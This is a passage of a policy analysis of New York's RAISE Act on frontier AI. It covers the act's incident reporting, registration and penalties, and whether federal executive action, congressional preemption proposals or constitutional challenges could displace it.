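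DIGIT can choose to share the reports with other governments. Narayan proposes that New York send them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would need no new legislation. California and Illinois also require incident reporting, as AEI notes, and the same companies operate in all three states. A report filed in New York within 72 hours could reach California well before California's own 15-day deadline. But New York exempts the reports only from its own public-records law, so they might become public in another state unless that state's law also exempts them.

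### Registration and the new office

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its owners, and three contacts who can answer the state's questions. A private company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many large companies have no such owner. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

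Registration resembles a license, except that the law does not expressly let DIGIT turn away a company that files a complete statement and pays. The main benefit may be a public list of registered companies. Bot Mutiny points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement of the registration portal names any company the law covers. A company's revenue or the amount of computing behind its models may not be public either.

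A company that fails to file or to correct false information faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year without registering. A company that does not pay its share can still be made to pay it. The attorney general might also argue that the statement is a document the company had to "transmit", which would trigger the larger penalties described below.

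DIGIT has had little time to prepare. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, seven weeks before the deadline. Coverage of the launch mentions no proposed rules.

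Funding should be less of a problem, because the large developers pay for the office. The law divides the cost "pro rata" without specifying whether the shares depend on revenue, computing or something else, so DIGIT will have to decide that too.

DIGIT's rulemaking power could matter more than anything the office has done so far. Section 1429 lets it consider new reporting requirements, including follow-up information after an incident. DIGIT could also try to require reports of stolen weights even when no one is hurt. A company might object that the legislature had such a rule in the June 2025 text and replaced it. New York's highest court accepted a related argument in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a health agency's smoking rules partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. DIGIT would answer that section 1429 expressly mentions new reporting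 requirements, and that the rule would add a separate report without changing the definition of a critical safety incident.

Hochul also said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. Section 1429 would probably let DIGIT require companies to disclose whether they have one. Requiring them to build one would be harder to justify, because that is neither a reporting requirement nor an obvious way to implement an existing duty.

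### The attorney general's unit and the penalties

DIGIT can impose the registration penalties itself, but the attorney general has to sue for the larger ones. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new team for this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit was still hiring when EconoTimes reported the announcement. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists laws on matters other than catastrophic risk that the unit will also help enforce, covering chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI.

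In September, James's office also urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Their tips could reveal incidents that a company decided not to report. Anonymity is weaker than legal protection, though, because an employer may be able to guess who reported an incident that only five people saw.

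Section 1427 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The section covers failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaching the company's own framework. People harmed by a model cannot sue under this law, but they may have a claim under other law, such as negligence.

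A smaller developer has the same duty to report within 72 hours, but section 1427 provides no penalty if it stays silent.

The final text of the RAISE Act no longer mentions injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it. Under New York's law on AI companions, the attorney general can seek an injunction as well as penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. At the maximum rate, those penalties would pass $1 million after 67 days.

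Another statute may allow the attorney general to seek an injunction. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop "repeated" or "persistent" illegality in the conduct of a business, and the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law. A single late report would probably not be enough, but a company that kept operating without registering, or repeatedly ignored its framework, could face an order to stop. The attorney general might also be able to use section 63(12) against smaller developers. A company could argue that the legislature deliberately dropped injunctions from the RAISE Act, but the clause preserving other remedies makes that argument hard to win.

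### Whether the penalties are large enough

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, about $2,100 a second, the company takes in enough to cover the $3 million maximum penalty in about 23 minutes and the daily fine for not registering in about half a second.

Whether a fine deters a company depends less on its size relative to revenue than on whether obeying the law costs more than breaking it. Filing a short confidential report takes very little staff time, so even a modest fine could make it worthwhile. The greater burden is legal exposure, because DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, and a report that a company lost control of a model may also be evidence that it broke its framework. A company unsure whether an event must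 be reported therefore has some reason to decide that it does not. The fine is weakest where safety would require delaying a major release, since a few weeks' delay could cost a company far more than $3 million.

A company that failed to report 20 incidents could owe up to $58 million in penalties. But the law does not define how to count violations, and a long breach of one promise might count only once. The company could argue for a single count because section 1427, unlike the registration section, does not set its fine by the day.

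Publicity may deter the largest companies more than the fines do. A lawsuit puts allegations on the public record, where customers and investors can read them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's suit called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. Those accusations could do more damage than a $1 million penalty. New York can make similar accusations only if it learns what happened. A company that fails to report an incident avoids both the publicity and the fine unless an employee or a victim comes forward.

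## How federal action could displace the law

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or "preempts," state law where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law expressly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts also find preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or where federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state law. A federal agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it.

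Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI, so the RAISE Act currently has little federal law to conflict with. The Trump administration wants a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, and in the meantime it has looked for other ways to weaken them. Opponents also argue that some state AI laws violate the Constitution, and a court that agreed could strike those laws down even if Congress never acts.

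### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after some Republican legislators failed to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to must-pass bills (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes (law firm ZwillGen, *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025).

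The president can direct federal agencies to act against state laws. The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. It also told two of the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with such laws.

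Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the act looked like an obvious target. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues expected Commerce to find it burdensome and thought the Justice Department would probably sue. The order tells Commerce to flag laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the RAISE Act consists largely of disclosure duties. The order also proposes a federal bill to preempt state AI laws. The proposal exempts laws on child safety but not laws on catastrophic risk.

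Little of this has affected New York so far. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026), but Commerce missed its 11 March deadline for the list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found no list six weeks later, and Commerce does not appear to have published one since. The delay matters because the threat to broadband funding depends on the list, as does the order's instruction that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could displace much of the RAISE Act, although it is far from clear that any existing statute gives the FCC power over AI models.

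The Justice Department went to court before the list came out. In April it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state AI law that the order singled out, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither is a frontier-safety law, and the department does not appear to have sued over New York's law, SB 53 or Illinois's law.

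The Justice Department's argument against Colorado's AI law would not work against New York's. The department claimed that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, and the RAISE Act contains no such duty. Still, the Colorado case shows that a lawsuit can weaken a state law before any judge rules on it. After the department joined xAI's lawsuit, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided on a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado has since revised the law, though its governor had been asking for changes long before xAI sued.

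The department announced another AI task force in November. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is different from challenging state laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also late, but on 1 July it proposed a policy on state laws that affect AI models' output. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output in ways they would not expect, even to comply with state law. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

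Even if the FTC is right about its powers, the policy would have little effect on the RAISE Act, because the act does not tell companies what their models should say. A company might promise in its framework to train a model to refuse requests for help with bioweapons, but that would be its own choice. The FTC also accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception, and a published framework could include such statements.

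### The constitutional argument against state AI laws

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) applies the dormant Commerce Clause to the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, which helped to fund the campaign against the bill. Their main test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

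They argue that the law would burden a start-up without a legal department, which would have to divert money and staff from its product to safety protocols and disclosures. The start-up could not avoid the law by leaving New York, because anyone can download an open model and run it there, and users can easily get around geographic blocks. It could not recover the cost from people who use its model for free. It also could not limit its disclosures to New York, since the law covers the developer's safety practices wherever they take place. As for the law's benefits, they doubt that procedural duties make anyone safer, because a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still offer a harmful product.

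Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that developing frontier models affects the security and economy of the whole country, so only the federal government should regulate it. States, in Frazier's view, should regulate how people use the models within their borders. If New York changes how a laboratory trains a model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, though they cannot vote in New York.

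The usual reply relies on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork eaten there came from other states. The Supreme Court let the ban stand. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. The lead opinion stressed that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there.

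State laws can still be challenged after *Ross*. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost partly because one of those five, Justice Barrett, thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against money. The four dissenters would have sent the case back to a lower court to apply *Pike*, not invalidated the law, as Perault and Ramaswamy write they would have.

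Frazier argues that AI differs from pork because a farmer can build a second pigpen, but a laboratory cannot afford a second training run for a model that may cost a billion dollars. This is a good argument against a state law that dictates how to train a model, but a much weaker one against the RAISE Act, which lets a company train as it likes and requires it to document its safety practices and keep its promises. A company can use the same framework in every state. If a promise in the framework turns out to require an expensive change to training, the company can amend it, since the promise was its own.

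The final text also removes much of what Perault and Ramaswamy objected to. It drops the deployment ban, which they feared could stop a developer in Washington State from releasing an open model anywhere. Start-ups below the revenue threshold do not need a framework. For a company that already complies with SB 53, New York's law mainly adds registration, a share of the state office's costs and a faster deadline for reporting incidents. A court would probably not find those burdens clearly excessive, even if it doubted the law's benefits.

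The exemption for academic research is legally vulnerable because it covers accredited colleges in New York but not those elsewhere. An out-of-state university could argue that this discriminates against interstate commerce, which courts treat more severely than merely burdening it. But few if any universities train models large enough for the law to cover, and a court could fix the problem by widening or removing the exemption.

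The First Amendment may pose a greater danger to the law than the Commerce Clause. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to a rule that made advertisers disclose plain facts. In its challenge to a California law on training data, xAI argues that this test should apply only to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a court accepted this argument, it would also call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question.

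New York could respond that a test result is a plain fact about a product. But a company's judgment of how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, and the state would find it harder to justify requiring the company to publish it. If a court struck down only the duty to publish, companies might still have to write and follow frameworks, but outside groups could no longer check them.

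### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Congress could displace the law more completely than any agency, and it has considered doing so several times. On 1 July 2025, less than three weeks after New York's legislature passed the June 2025 text, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have restricted state regulation without replacing it with federal safety rules. Later proposals combine preemption with federal duties, so their effect on New York's law depends on what they would still allow states to do.

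A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. The federal minimum wage works this way, and New York's minimum wage is more than twice as high. A federal ceiling prevents states from requiring anything beyond the federal rule. New York could keep and tighten the RAISE Act under a floor, but could lose it under a ceiling even if the federal rule were weaker.

The White House published its request for a federal law that would preempt state laws on 20 March 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026), a week before Hochul signed the final text. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating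 the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still regulate the use and deployment of models.

The draft would replace New York's law with similar federal standards. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it would require published frameworks. It is stricter in some respects. It would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, so the penalty for a four-day violation could exceed New York's $3 million maximum. In a document, Trahan's office also promised auditing and whistleblower protections, which New York's law lacks. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, so Letitia James's new unit would still have a role in enforcement.

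Trahan's office described the frontier laws of New York, California and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption. New York would probably lose its registration system and its power to add reporting rules for frontier developers. It might argue that developers must still publish a report with each new model, because the release of a model triggers that duty and the draft spares laws on deployment. New York could presumably enforce its law again when the three years ended, since preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

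In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On frontier safety alone, the draft arguably passes that test, but it would reduce protection if a new danger emerged within the three years and states could not respond.

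Other proposals followed, including the FRONTIER Act in July. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would override state AI laws, but also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests.

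That bill would prevent states from setting stricter rules, but it could protect people better than the law it displaced. It would give the federal government a power to stop dangerous releases, similar to the one New York removed when it rewrote the RAISE Act. A supporter of the original act could reasonably prefer the federal bill to New York's final text, provided that the federal government used the power.

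Anthropic's proposal was more cautious. In October, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

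Trahan has since revised the June proposal, and the SAFE AI Act, outlined on 19 November, would keep stronger state laws. A federal minimum of this kind would leave most of New York's law in place, but Congress would have to define "stronger". New York might have a stricter reporting deadline than the federal law but a narrower list of reportable incidents. The state could keep its deadline if courts compared the laws one provision at a time, but it might lose the whole law if they compared them as a whole.

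### New York's provision for a federal reporting standard

Section 1422 of the RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. A company could then comply with New York's requirement by reporting to the federal government, without preparing a second report on the same incident.

SB 53 has a similar clause, under which a developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it also violates California's law. The state gives up its own reporting form and deadline but can still punish a company that doesn't report.

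The clause covers only incident reports, so companies would still need a framework and have to register. It also lets New York decide what qualifies. The voluntary federal reviews of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026 would not obviously qualify, because they take place before a model's release and would not report later accidents. If Congress passed a ceiling, companies would not need the clause, because the federal law would displace the state's reporting duty whether or not DIGIT agreed. The clause would be most useful under a floor, where both duties could otherwise apply.

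### One national rule or continued state action

The best argument for a single national rule is about future state laws more than current ones. New York's law and SB 53 are so similar that a company can comply with both by following the stricter version of each duty. But Illinois already requires outside evaluation, and other states could require different tests of the same model or conflicting safeguards. A federal agency would also have access to classified information about biological and nuclear weapons that a state office would probably lack. In a letter to the Commerce Department posted by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, members of Congress argued that a patchwork of state rules threatens American leadership in AI.

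Defenders of state laws can point out that there is no national rule for those laws to conflict with. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's most serious dangers before the midterm elections. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that Illinois's legislature passed its frontier bill almost unanimously, with Republican support. The Obernolte-Trahan draft also shares its main definitions with the state laws, which suggests that states have helped Congress work out what a federal law might include.

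Many state officials want a federal law too. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). The argument for uniformity is strong once Congress has a working standard. Until then, preempting the RAISE Act would again leave the largest developers with voluntary promises instead of enforceable duties.

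The dispute also entered Bores's campaign for Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors a national framework, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and made him its first target. Its leaders cited the RAISE Act as an example of the patchwork of state laws they opposed.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could lead to a federal standard. The new majority makes a moratorium on state laws without federal rules to replace them less likely, but Trump can veto a bill that leaves state laws in place, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A compromise would probably have to preempt some state law to satisfy the White House and impose real federal duties on developers to satisfy Democrats.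 Unless the outgoing Congress acts in its last weeks, the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress meets.
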